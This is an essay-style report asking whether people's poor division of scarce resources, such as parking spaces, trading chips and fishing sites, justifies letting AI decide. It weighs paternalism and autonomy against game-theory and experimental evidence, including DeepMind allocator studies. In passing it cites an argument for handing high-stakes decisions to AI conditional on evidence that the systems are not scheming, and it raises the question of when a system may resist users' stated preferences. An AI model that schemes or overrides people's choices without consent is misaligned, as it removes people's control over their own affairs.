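# Does poor human division of resources justify handing the decision to AI?

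## What is the argument for handing allocation to AI?

Allocation means deciding who gets how much of something scarce, such as hospital beds, school places, an inheritance or the desks by the window. People usually do it themselves, by bargaining, voting, queueing or drawing lots, or they leave it to an official. Institutions have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help divide some resources, including housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and food donations (Das, 2022, *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*). Some people would go further, arguing that if AI divides scarce things better than people do, it should make the decision itself, even if people are reluctant to give it up.

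In a small example, twelve people drive to an office with eight parking spaces, and on the first of each month they spend most of a morning arguing over who gets one. The same four junior colleagues usually lose, and one of the winners works from home on Fridays and leaves the space empty.

An allocation is suboptimal if it is worse than an available alternative by a stated standard, and this car park's allocation is suboptimal by several. The plainest fault is the space left empty on Fridays. Lending it to one of the four would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Another standard is surplus, the total gain that people make from a division compared with having none. Suppose a space is worth £90 a month to a colleague with a long drive and £20 to one who lives two bus stops away. Moving the space from the second colleague to the first raises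 the surplus by £70 a month. The move alone isn't a Pareto improvement, because the second colleague loses a space, but it becomes one if the first pays the second £50 a month for it.

A third standard is fairness. The car park offers 96 months of parking a year. Eight colleagues now get twelve months each and four get none, an arrangement called caste. Under turn-taking, each of them would get eight months. If a space is worth the same to everyone, both arrangements produce the same surplus, and switching to turn-taking would make eight people worse off, so caste passes the first two standards but fails this one. *MAD Chairs* (2025), a game theory paper, proves that turn-taking dominates caste when caste is its only competitor, but the proof applies to a population of perfectly intelligent players and doesn't predict what a real office would do.

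### The four premises

Suppose someone now proposes that an AI system assign the spaces. The general argument behind the proposal runs:

1. People persistently divide resources worse than they could.
2. An AI system would divide them better.
3. A better division is a reason to give the AI system the decision.
4. No weightier reason favours leaving people to decide.

So the decision should pass to AI.

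In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka considers the argument that, given how fallible people are, they may do one another a disservice by not turning to AI. She notes that some would call turning to it a responsibility, but she rejects this conclusion for many high-stakes decisions.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual only once someone has fixed the standard, and fixing it is a moral choice. Das separates the questions that any allocation system has to answer: what counts as a desirable outcome, what would happen to different people under different allocations, how to optimise within the limits that fairness sets, and what incentives the system creates. Data can help a great deal in predicting outcomes, but the office cannot work out from data whether seniority ought to count. Both premises must also use the same standard. Evidence that colleagues leave surplus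 unclaimed and evidence that AI draws up fair rotas do not together support handing allocation to AI, because the first concerns efficiency and the second concerns fairness.

Premise 2 already implies that a better division exists, since an AI system would produce one. Premise 1 adds that the poor division persists, which matters because a group that made one bad division last month, and would correct it next month unaided, has little reason to bring in anyone else.

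Premises 3 and 4 are moral. Premise 3 claims only that a better division counts in favour of a transfer, not that it settles the matter. Even so, it moves from the quality of a decision to who should make it, and that move needs defending. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) denies that better policy outcomes, even demonstrated ones, settle whether an agent has the right to govern. In *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (2018), the philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a similar point about government policies that try to correct people's mistakes. Such a policy must make people better off than their own mistakes would leave them, but it can do so and still be undesirable, because it extends the reach of government dangerously or leaves people less able to manage their own lives.

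Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 4. Defending it requires considering everything that might favour people deciding for themselves, and judging that none of it outweighs the gain.

### Autonomy and paternalism

The consideration most likely to weigh against this argument is autonomy, governing one's own life by one's own judgement. Philosophers disagree about what else autonomy involves, but *Autonomy by Design*, a paper on AI decision support, treats self-governance as a core that different accounts share. A group can have autonomy, in that it settles its own affairs, while some of its members have very little. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), observed that what people call self-government is really the government "of each by all the rest". The four junior colleagues are governed in this way. If the office gave up its monthly argument, the eight would lose a good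 deal of control over their parking, while the four would lose hardly any.

Whether such a loss counts depends on how one defines a Pareto improvement. Suppose an AI system reproduced the colleagues' usual allocation exactly and saved them the morning. If only parking and time count, everyone gains. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) extends the economists' definition to include rights bearing on autonomy as well as goods. The extended and classical definitions agree when those rights are the same under every available alternative and no AI system counts as having welfare of its own. But handing over a decision changes the rights. If a colleague values having a say more than the time saved, the change makes that colleague worse off and is not a Pareto improvement. The paper also treats some protected rights as fixed limits on what can be exchanged, which would suit anyone who thinks votes should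 not be for sale.

Paternalism is interfering with people's choices without their consent, for their own good. Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, gives it three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by omitting it, when

- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does so without Y's consent;
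- X does so only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

The condition about consent also covers people who don't know they are being interfered with, since they have not consented even though they have not refused. A system that altered people's choices without their noticing would therefore meet it. The word "only" makes the condition about motive strict. A rule that stops the colleagues from wasting their own morning could satisfy it, but a compulsory rota that takes four months of parking a year from each of eight people for the sake of the other four fits it badly.

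Hausman prefers a definition of paternalism that leaves out interference with liberty. On this definition, a policy is paternalist if it aims, for a person's benefit, to replace a judgement that properly belongs to that person with the policy-maker's view of what they should do. The difference matters for AI because it can strongly influence people's choices without forbidding them anything.

Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary ones. Dworkin illustrates the difference with a case from Mill, in which a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right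 to stop him anyway. In the office, a soft paternalist could insist that the colleagues look at the figures on the empty Friday space before they settle anything. If they understand the figures and still keep their old arrangement, only a hard paternalist can overrule them for their own good.

Dworkin also distinguishes correcting people's means from correcting their ends. A weak paternalist interferes when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own aims, and a strong paternalist also interferes when the aims seem mistaken. An AI system would be correcting the colleagues' means if it found a quicker way to honour seniority, and their ends if it abolished seniority as unfair. Skill at prediction, however great, doesn't show that the system has the right ends.

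### Advice, chosen delegation and imposed allocation

"Handing the decision to AI" can mean very different things morally. With advice, the AI recommends and people decide. With chosen delegation, people agree to let the AI decide and can take the decision back. With imposed allocation, the AI's decision binds people who have not agreed to it.

Advice easily meets premise 4, because the colleagues can adopt or reject a proposed rota and lose at most the time it took to read. Mill, the best-known opponent of interference, thought a person's own good justified reasoning with them or persuading them. Advice can still erode people's independence if it turns into steering. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns that framing choices for people's benefit threatens their autonomy when AI does it at scale. This risk calls for designing advisers carefully rather than going without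 them.

Delegation that people choose requires more trust, but because they consent to it, it isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people also choose whether to make choices, and that respecting a preference not to choose is the opposite of paternalism. A colleague who is sick of the monthly quarrel and would gladly let a program end it is exercising judgement. The consent is incomplete if eight of the twelve vote to delegate and the other four object, because the allocation is then imposed on those four. It is also weakened if the office lets its own way of settling things lapse, because the office may then be unable in practice to take the decision back.

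Premise 4 becomes hard to meet when allocation is imposed, because the gain has to outweigh the objections of people who heard the case and said no, or who were never asked. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) list unjustified paternalism, coercion and domination among the ways that dealings between AI systems and people can go wrong, and they require AI systems to respect people's basic rights as well as benefit them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to say what flourishing is.

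If AI advice would secure most of the improvement, the case for imposing an allocation rests only on the gains that advice would miss. Those gains can be real. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 243 people negotiated trades with an AI adviser, an AI coach or an AI delegate that acted for them. Participants preferred the adviser but earned most when they had access to the delegate. The paper attributes the difference in earnings to people changing, overriding or ignoring what the adviser and coach recommended. But participants could decline to use the delegate, so the result supports offering delegation and provides little evidence about compelling it.

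### From Mill to choice engines

The moral premises reopen the question of whether people may be compelled for their own good, which Mill thought settled. *On Liberty* allows society to compel a member only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." A warrant here is a moral reason strong enough to make an intervention permissible. Mill made exceptions for children and, notoriously, for what he called "backward states of society", where he thought a despot might rule for the people's improvement. The second exception is awkward for Mill's admirers, since an advocate of AI control could claim that every human society is backward compared with a sufficiently capable machine.

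The next step came from behavioural economics, which studies how people's actual choices depart from the rational ideal. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argued that the presumption against interference usually assumes that people choose well, or at least far better than third parties could choose for them, and that the evidence for this is thin. In one study they cite, employees compared their own retirement portfolio, unlabelled, with one copying the median choice of their colleagues, and only 20 percent preferred their own. In another, initial enrolment in a company savings plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when the employer enrolled staff automatically and let them opt out. These findings concern choices people make for themselves, which is a different task from dividing things among several people. Still, premises 1 and 2 have the same form, that people do this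 badly and someone else could do it better.

Thaler and Sunstein did not go as far as that conclusion. They wanted institutions to steer people while leaving every option open, and said they were not defending paternalism that blocks choices. Others took the same findings further. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) describes three camps: libertarian paternalists, who keep to nudges that people can refuse; antipaternalists, who would at most strengthen people's ability to choose; and coercive paternalists, including the philosopher Sarah Conly, who would allow mandates and bans where the benefits exceed the costs. Sunstein thinks the welfare case for coercion, based on how well people's lives go for them, is strongest when all or most choosers err, and weaker when people differ.

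Differences between people were also one of Hausman's reasons for caution. Policy-makers cannot know each citizen's detailed options and aspirations, so they can correct only general or systematic mistakes. A cafeteria manager may know that fruit is usually better for people than cake, but be wrong about a customer who has just lost a job and needs the cake. Personalised AI might supply some of this missing knowledge, which is probably the most important thing it adds to the older argument. Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) describes "choice engines", AI systems that would help consumers overcome missing information and bias while respecting their different values. The proposal mostly keeps freedom of choice, but in an earlier article, *Brave new world?* (2025), Sunstein allowed that such engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of the costs they impose on others. He also warned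 that the engines might have biases of their own, including some that no human shows.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that most high-stakes decisions should pass from people to AI systems, because these systems could come to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. The handover would require strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, success with lower-stakes decisions, no locking in of their present values, and a period in which people still make most of the large decisions in consultation with AI. The essay also defends premise 4 directly, arguing that on several plausible views a system of decision-making is desirable because of the quality of its decisions, whether or not anyone votes on them. However, the argument relies heavily on the size of the stakes, which in the essay include the fate of vast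 numbers of future minds, and nothing comparable is at stake in a car park. The essay also compares the transfer to electing representatives, and two of the routes it favours, bargains between parties and a growing public willingness to let AI decide, look more like chosen delegation than compulsion.

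## How badly do people divide resources?

Premise 1 is that people persistently divide resources worse than they could. Testing this requires measuring how much people lose when they divide things themselves and whether the loss continues over time. Both are hard to measure in ordinary life because nobody knows exactly what a parking space or a hospital bed is worth to each person who wants it. Researchers therefore use games in which they set the payoffs, so they can calculate the best possible result and how far short of it a group falls.

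### Five players and four buttons

One of the simplest such games comes from *MAD Chairs*, in which Chris Santos-Lang and Christopher Homan compare turn-taking with caste. It resembles musical chairs, except that people who fight over a chair all lose it ("MAD" stands for mutually assured destruction). The game has an indefinite number of rounds, and in each one five players simultaneously press one of four buttons. A player who is alone on a button wins $10, and players who share a button win nothing. At least two players must share, so at most three can win and a round pays out at most $30.

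If all five players choose at random among the four buttons, each wins only when nobody else presses the same button, which has a probability of (3/4)⁴, or about 32 percent. On average, about 1.6 players win per round, and the group collects a little over half of the available money. Three players win in fewer than one round in four, and nobody wins in about one round in eight.

Caste and turn-taking both end this waste. Each relies on a record of who has won while others lost, which Santos-Lang and Homan treat as a debt that winners owe to losers. Under caste, the players with the largest debts get buttons to themselves and the two with the smallest collide. Turn-taking reverses this, so the players who are owed most get buttons to themselves and the two biggest debtors collide. In Santos-Lang and Homan's example, two players have $20 each after three rounds, one has $10 and two have nothing.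 Under caste, the three who already have money win the fourth round, and the totals become $30, $30, $20, $0 and $0. If the group takes turns instead, the totals become $20, $20, $20, $10 and $10.

| How the five play | Winners per round | How often each player wins | Paid out over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.6 on average | 32% | about $1,580 |
| Caste | 3 | three players always, two never | $3,000 |
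| Turn-taking | 3 | 60% | $3,000 |
| Four against one | 3 | four players 75%, one never | $3,000 |

As in the car park, caste and turn-taking produce the same surplus and differ only in fairness. Someone who measured only the money would see nothing to correct in a group that had settled into caste.

Getting rid of the waste also takes very little intelligence. In *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization*, Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007) analysed a related problem in which many labourers each choose a restaurant every day without consulting one another. There are as many restaurants as labourers, and each restaurant can serve only one person. If the labourers choose at random, they fill about 63 percent of the restaurants. If everyone who ate yesterday heads for the best restaurant today, the figure drops to about 43 percent. But when the restaurants are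 all alike, everyone can end up with lunch if those who ate return to the same restaurant and those who didn't try one that was empty.

There are as many places as labourers. When there are too few places, people who keep returning to the same one leave somebody permanently without. Santos-Lang and Homan point out that, among a fixed set of players, caste eventually means each player takes the same chair as in the previous round. Caste may therefore be the easiest way for a group to stop wasting resources, which would help to explain why people fall into it. Their expectation that human players will drift towards caste is only a hypothesis, as is their more hopeful one that people would switch to turn-taking once a screen showed them the recommended moves.

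### Would caste last?

The main theorem in *MAD Chairs* assumes that caste and turn-taking are the only possible strategies, and that players switch if and only if switching would improve their total winnings over an indefinite run of rounds. Under these assumptions, every caste player ends up taking turns, or at least winning as often as everyone else.

The proof starts with the lowest-ranked player who still follows caste. That player wins less often than average but would win as often as everyone else if all took turns, so they have a reason to switch to taking turns. Players who have switched press the button that caste reserves for the next player up. That player then loses every round and has the same reason to switch, and so on up to the top-ranked player.

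The weakest step in the argument concerns the lowest-ranked player. Both strategies send that player to the same crowded button, so switching alone gains them nothing. They gain only if others also switch, which the proof assumes will happen. The pressure on higher-ranked players also depends on an unusual rule that lets a loser spoil a winner's button without losing anything. In the office example, the facilities manager would probably intervene if the four junior colleagues began parking across other people's spaces.

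The theorem also leaves out a third strategy, which by the paper's own figures beats turn-taking for most of the players. Four of the five secretly agree to press a different button each, and reshuffle who takes which before every round. The fifth player always picks the same button as one of them, so those two lose and the other three win. Each member of the coalition therefore wins 75 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent under turn-taking, while the outsider never wins and cannot tell whom to retaliate against. With *n* players and *m* buttons, the members win (2*m* − *n*)/*m* of the time, so the strategy fails when there are many outsiders. A coalition of four in a group of seven would win only a quarter of their rounds, compared with three-sevenths if everyone took turns.

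A small rule change, letting players sit out a round, can make the conspiracy unattractive even among five. Turn-takers can then rest one player each round and win on all four buttons, so each player wins 80 percent of the time. Coalition members win only 75 percent of the time if the outsider refuses to sit out and keeps spoiling a button.

### What people do in the laboratory

These calculations describe strategies, and Santos-Lang and Homan tested language models, not people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about people. It reports on an online trading game with 216 participants in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each other colour has a random value between 10 cents and $1 that differs by player, and players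 can't see one another's values. Each player makes three proposals to swap some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two decide privately whether to accept, and if both do, one of them, chosen at random, makes the trade. Each person played two games and received in cash the value their chips had gained in one of them.

If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both, the first player gains 30 cents by trading a blue chip for a green one, and the second gains 40. Qian and colleagues added up such gains and compared the total with the most that an all-knowing planner could achieve by moving chips between players without leaving anyone worse off than at the start.

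People achieved 60 percent of the maximum possible gain from trade with two colours of chip, 59 percent with three, and 54 percent with four. Seventy-two people played each version. *Choose Your Agent* reuses the four-colour results as its human baseline and gives the figure more exactly as 53.7 percent, with a margin of 2.4 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that players tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, a habit most people would call decent. But trading one chip for one chip rules out many trades that would help both sides. Suppose a blue chip is worth 60 cents to its owner and 90 cents to another player, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. The owner will refuse to swap a blue chip for a green one because he would lose 10 cents. Trading three greens for two blues would leave each player 30 cents better off, but it looks uneven. People also turned down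 offers that would clearly have made them money. In one game, a player refused two green chips for three blue ones worth 30 cents each, giving up a 10-cent gain that he didn't recover in later trades.

Qian and colleagues think people may have been more rational than the totals suggest, since anyone who expects others to reject lopsided swaps has good reason not to propose them. The experiment is also weak evidence that the losses persist. People did slightly better in the second game than in the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two games in half an hour, played with strangers and without conversation, are also a poor guide to what colleagues would do after a year.

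Players in the chip game have some reason to hold out for a better price, but negotiators lose value even when they have no such reason. For example, two colleagues who share a room might both want the desks by the window. Each assumes the other wants them by the door, so they compromise on the middle. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on agreements of this kind, in which two parties have compatible interests but settle on something that both like less than another readily available solution. Often the parties don't realise that they want the same thing, but sometimes they settle for the worse outcome even when they do realise it.

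The earlier study *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that a substantial number of negotiators overlooked interests that matched completely, and that those who learned early what the other side wanted earned more than those who learned it late. This is better evidence for premise 1 than the chip game, because the negotiators could have improved the outcome without leaving anyone worse off, by doing little more than asking a question. But the experimenters put a matching interest into the task, so the results show that people miss such opportunities, not how many real disputes over desks or inheritances contain one.

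The most studied waste occurs in the ultimatum game. One person, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. Two people who cared only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer, because something is better than nothing. But *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent on average and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) combined several such analyses and reported nearly the same averages. The most common offer was an even split. The lowest share that responders would accept averaged 27 percent, and rejections fell steadily from almost certain for the lowest offers to rare for offers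 of half or more.

Every rejection wastes the entire surplus. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 gives up the $2 and also costs the proposer $8. At a rejection rate of 16 percent, pairs keep roughly 84 percent of the money, much more than the chip traders did, though the ultimatum game is a far easier task. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* reports an experiment with much larger stakes than earlier studies had used, in which rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose, which suggests that people are more willing to reject an offer on principle when it costs them little.

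These refusals are probably not mistakes. *Fairness overrides reputation* reports experiments in which responders faced the same offer, $8 for the proposer and $2 for themselves, in games that differed only in what else the proposer could have offered. They rejected it most often when the alternative was an even split, and significantly less often when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all $10. The $2 was the same each time, so the responders must have been reacting to how the proposer had treated them. Fear of rejection may also be one reason why so many proposers offer half. If so, anyone who counts rejections as waste should also count the fairer offers that the threat of rejection brings about. A responder who knowingly refuses the money has divided it badly if only the money lost matters, but may have divided it well if fairness matters too.

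### People also repair their divisions

Laboratory games usually end before the players have time to change the rules, but fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had years to change theirs. According to the SES Library, an archive of case studies at Arizona State University, severe conflict arose from 1960 onwards as growing numbers of net fishers crowded the better sites and set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's catch. Their problem resembled the one in MAD Chairs. Over about 15 years, they worked out a system in which they draw lots for the sites and then rotate, so that everyone has an equal chance at the best ones. The system deals with both of the faults that the button game separates, because it keeps the nets apart and stops the same fishers from always getting the worst sites.

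The case became famous through the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who spent much of her career studying how communities manage shared resources. Ostrom (1999) reported that field studies in every part of the world had found local groups creating such arrangements, sometimes with help from outside authorities. She acknowledged that other groups had never solved their problems, and two other inshore fisheries in Turkey are among the failures. Drawing lots works best where the sites yield about the same. Where they differ greatly, a fisher with a bad draw is tempted to ignore it, and the community needs something more to keep the arrangement working. Rotation probably helps, because a bad site is easier to accept when a better one comes next.

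People can learn to take turns much faster than that. When pairs of preschool children repeatedly played a game in which one of them had to swerve to avoid a collision, they mostly coordinated by taking turns. In the pairs that rarely did so, the dominant child got significantly more than the other, and the children quarrelled more. In experiments with other repeated games that set players' interests against each other, some but not all participants took turns in every version tested, and a chance to talk beforehand made cooperation more common. Talking also helps larger groups. In laboratory experiments where people draw on a shared resource, groups that can sit in a circle and discuss it usually cut their overharvesting substantially within a few rounds.

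All this is evidence against "persistently" in premise 1, at least as a claim about people in general. A group that knows its members, meets often and can change its own rules has a fair chance of repairing a bad division. Strangers who deal with one another only once have a much smaller chance. But Alanya also partly supports the premise, because the fishers waited fifteen years for a lottery, and those who lost out in the 1960s did not get those seasons back. In a case like the office car park, repair is also harder because the people who have the power to change the arrangement benefit from it.

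### Suboptimal compared with what?

Whether any of these divisions was suboptimal depends on which alternatives count as available. In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Demsetz (1969) criticized writers on public policy for comparing imperfect existing institutions with an ideal, which he called the "nirvana approach", instead of with other institutions that could really exist. In a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), he lists the fallacies to which this method is prone: that the grass is always greener elsewhere, that lunch can be free, and that people could be different. Comparing real alternatives is often difficult, however. *MAD Chairs* has a caste and a rota to compare, but in most real disputes only one arrangement can be observed. According to *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), Demsetz himself examined only one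 institution, private property, in a 1967 article that purported to compare several.

The objection seriously weakens the figure of 54 percent. The maximum in the chip game assumes a planner who knows what every chip is worth to every player, and free bargaining among people who keep their values private cannot be guaranteed to reach it. The same study includes a fairer comparison. Qian and colleagues also had simple statistical programs play the game among themselves, with the same private information and number of proposals as the people, and the programs achieved between 73 and 80 percent. With three or four colours, people captured about three-quarters of what the programs did. With two colours, the difference was not statistically significant. Even this comparison slightly favours the programs, because they accept any swap that benefits them, however lopsided. People could do the same,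 or meet a standard that counts every rejected ultimatum as waste, only if they stopped caring about being treated fairly.

The objection is weakest against lose-lose agreements, because a better deal was available that suited both parties as they were and needed no all-knowing planner. People could also improve on such deals without a machine. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team rather than one person, because the parties exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately. However, teams of friends reached fewer mutually beneficial agreements than teams of people who were not friends.

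Demsetz's test also applies to proposals to take the decision away from people. In the car park, the options to compare are the current monthly argument, the same argument with a list of last year's winners pinned to the wall, a draw with rotation on the Alanya model, and an AI system that the office could actually install, with its mistakes and running costs included. The comparison excludes an ideal rota that nobody has to draw up, check or enforce.

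## Do AI systems divide resources better?

In the chip game, simple statistical programs captured more of the available gains than human traders did, but each program traded for itself. Premise 2 is about a system that decides for a whole group, and the evidence for it depends heavily on the kind of system. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained AI systems on a single game, and those systems divided its money better than standard formulas and, in one test, better than people did. General-purpose language models, which an office is much more likely to install, have done worse as allocators, sometimes worse than a random draw.

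### A rule that people voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four play an investment game for real money. Each round, every player receives coins, decides how many to put into a shared fund, and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent and is then divided among the players according to a rule. One player, the "head", receives 10 coins a round. The other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each.

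If the rule pays everyone the same, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so each player does best by contributing nothing, although the group does best if everyone contributes everything. Other rules change that incentive. Suppose the head has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others have 4 each and put in all of them. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and three standard rules divide it as follows:

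| Rule | Basis of payment | Head gets back | Each of the others gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poorer players for giving what they can, but the head loses money by contributing. Even if all four players contribute everything, the head puts in 10 coins and gets back 8.8. In an early experiment, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule while the head's contributions stayed flat, which left less money for everyone.

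The DeepMind team looked for a rule that players would prefer to all three. It trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted in earlier games. It then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to increase a reward, to find the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played under that rule, and the team used their games in the next round of training.

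In the main test, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the standard rules, then voted on which to use in a final paid block. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came mostly from groups that started out fairly equal. Where the starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47.4 percent of the votes, which was not reliably different from an even split.

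The winning rule mostly follows the liberal egalitarian idea of rewarding contributions relative to people's means, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. The team trained a second AI system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and its rule was harsher. When players started out unequal, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, the richer player stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less. People preferred the first system's rule by 57.2 percent to 42.8 percent, so much of its success probably came from training it on a realistic model of human players.

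Koster and colleagues also recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for about an hour to redistribute the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. A further 244 people then played one game under a human referee and one under the AI's rule. Of these, 63.3 percent voted for the AI, even though only the referees could take earlier rounds into account. The referees responded less than the AI's rule to what players contributed, and they gave too little to poorer players who had put in most of what they had.

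This comparison supports premise 2 more directly than the contests between formulas do, because the human referees and the AI did the same job with the same aim. The test was still limited, because the referees had an hour's training while the AI had data from thousands of participants, and because it used only one set of starting amounts. It also measured success by popularity, and more than a third of the voters preferred the human referee. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win majorities could neglect minorities, and say their results do not support "AI government".

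### A pool that can run dry

In the investment game, a bad rule costs the players money but cannot end the game. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an AI allocator a pool that could run out. Four players share a field that holds at most 200 flowers. In each of 40 rounds, a manager hands out flowers, and each player decides how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. The number returned grows by 40 percent. If the manager hands out the whole field each round and everyone keeps 29 percent, the field just about refills, and the group can earn about 57 flowers a round indefinitely. Anyone who keeps more earns more in that round but leaves less for the group.

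The team compared the AI with managers that followed a formula. If *R* is the number of flowers in the field, *c* is what a player returned in the previous round and *C* is what all four returned, the player's next allocation is

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*

The weight *w* determines how much the manager ignores past behaviour. At *w* = 1 everyone gets an equal share, and at *w* = 0 shares are proportional to what each player returned. Suppose four players each receive 50 flowers in the first round and return 50, 25, 25 and none. The 100 returned flowers grow to 140. An equal manager gives everyone 35, including the player who returned nothing. A proportional manager gives 70, 35, 35 and nothing. A mixed manager, with *w* = 0.5, gives 52.5, 35, 35 and 17.5.

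Equal sharing lets players live off what others return, and the field usually collapses. Proportional sharing permanently excludes any player who returns nothing in one round, because that player receives nothing in the next and so has nothing to return. In many groups, this left only one active player.

The AI allocator did not have to follow the formula. It used the size of the field, the previous round's allocations and returns, and a memory of the game so far to decide what share of the field to give each player and how much to hold back. The researchers collected 537 games from human groups, trained virtual players to imitate them, and then trained the allocator on the virtual players to maximise everyone's total earnings over 40 rounds. They tested the allocator on 40 new groups of people and each formula on another 40. The table gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that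 is zero when everyone earns the same and approaches one when one person earns everything.

| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Of those, games with all four still in | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | all | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | all | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| AI allocator | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Groups under the AI earned about 150 percent more than groups under the proportional manager, which was the best of the three formulas. The equal and mixed managers look fairer in the table mainly because their groups earned so little that players' earnings could not differ much. Still, on average the AI kept no more players in the game than the mixed manager did.

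The allocator had learned a strategy between always forgiving and never forgiving. When a player returned nothing, it typically cut that player off for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer that drew the player back in. It also divided the flowers more equally when they were plentiful and more strictly when they were scarce. This strategy raised both earnings and equality, although the allocator's training target did not include equality.

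Koster and colleagues then wrote a one-line rule that copied this behaviour. They kept the formula but set *w* to (*R*/200)²², so that it rises with the size of the field. The large exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the field is nearly full: *w* is about 0.002 at 150 flowers, 0.1 at 180 and 0.32 at 190. Once the field is full, everyone gets an equal share, including players who had dropped out.

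In a second experiment, groups earned about as much under this rule as under the AI, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then retrained the AI on a much larger set of games and compared the two again, with 80 groups under each. This time groups earned more under the AI, but earnings were again more equal under the simple rule. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more eager to play under it again.

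Part of that preference may come from how the researchers described the two managers. Players under the simple rule read that the manager would give to everyone when flowers were plentiful and favour those who returned most when flowers were scarce. Players under the AI read only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, which the researchers deliberately made less informative. A fuller explanation might have made the AI more popular, though a neural network with a memory is hard to explain in two sentences.

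The AI's advantage over proportional sharing persisted as players gained experience. In a final experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional manager, even though those players had read an explanation of the 29 percent rule.

None of these groups could talk, vote or agree on penalties, because the researchers wanted to know what an allocator could do where people cannot organise themselves. The experiment therefore compares an AI with three formulas rather than with four people managing a field together. Demsetz's test requires comparing the AI with a group that can talk and make its own rules, as the fishers of Alanya did.

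In a follow-up without human participants, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated a population in which each member shares several overlapping pools with neighbours. Members changed strategy according to a formula rather than by imitating human data. Equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero, while proportional sharing held it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned allocator raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent and lowered the coefficient to about 0.3. Here too, the researchers could replace the allocator with a simpler rule, based on how many neighbours each member has, that did nearly as well. If that pattern holds among real people, the most useful result of such a system may be a readable rule that people can apply without keeping the system in charge.

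### Language models as allocators

The DeepMind allocators can only play their own games. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can attempt any allocation someone can describe to it. That makes it much easier to use in an office, but nobody has trained it on thousands of the office's past arguments.

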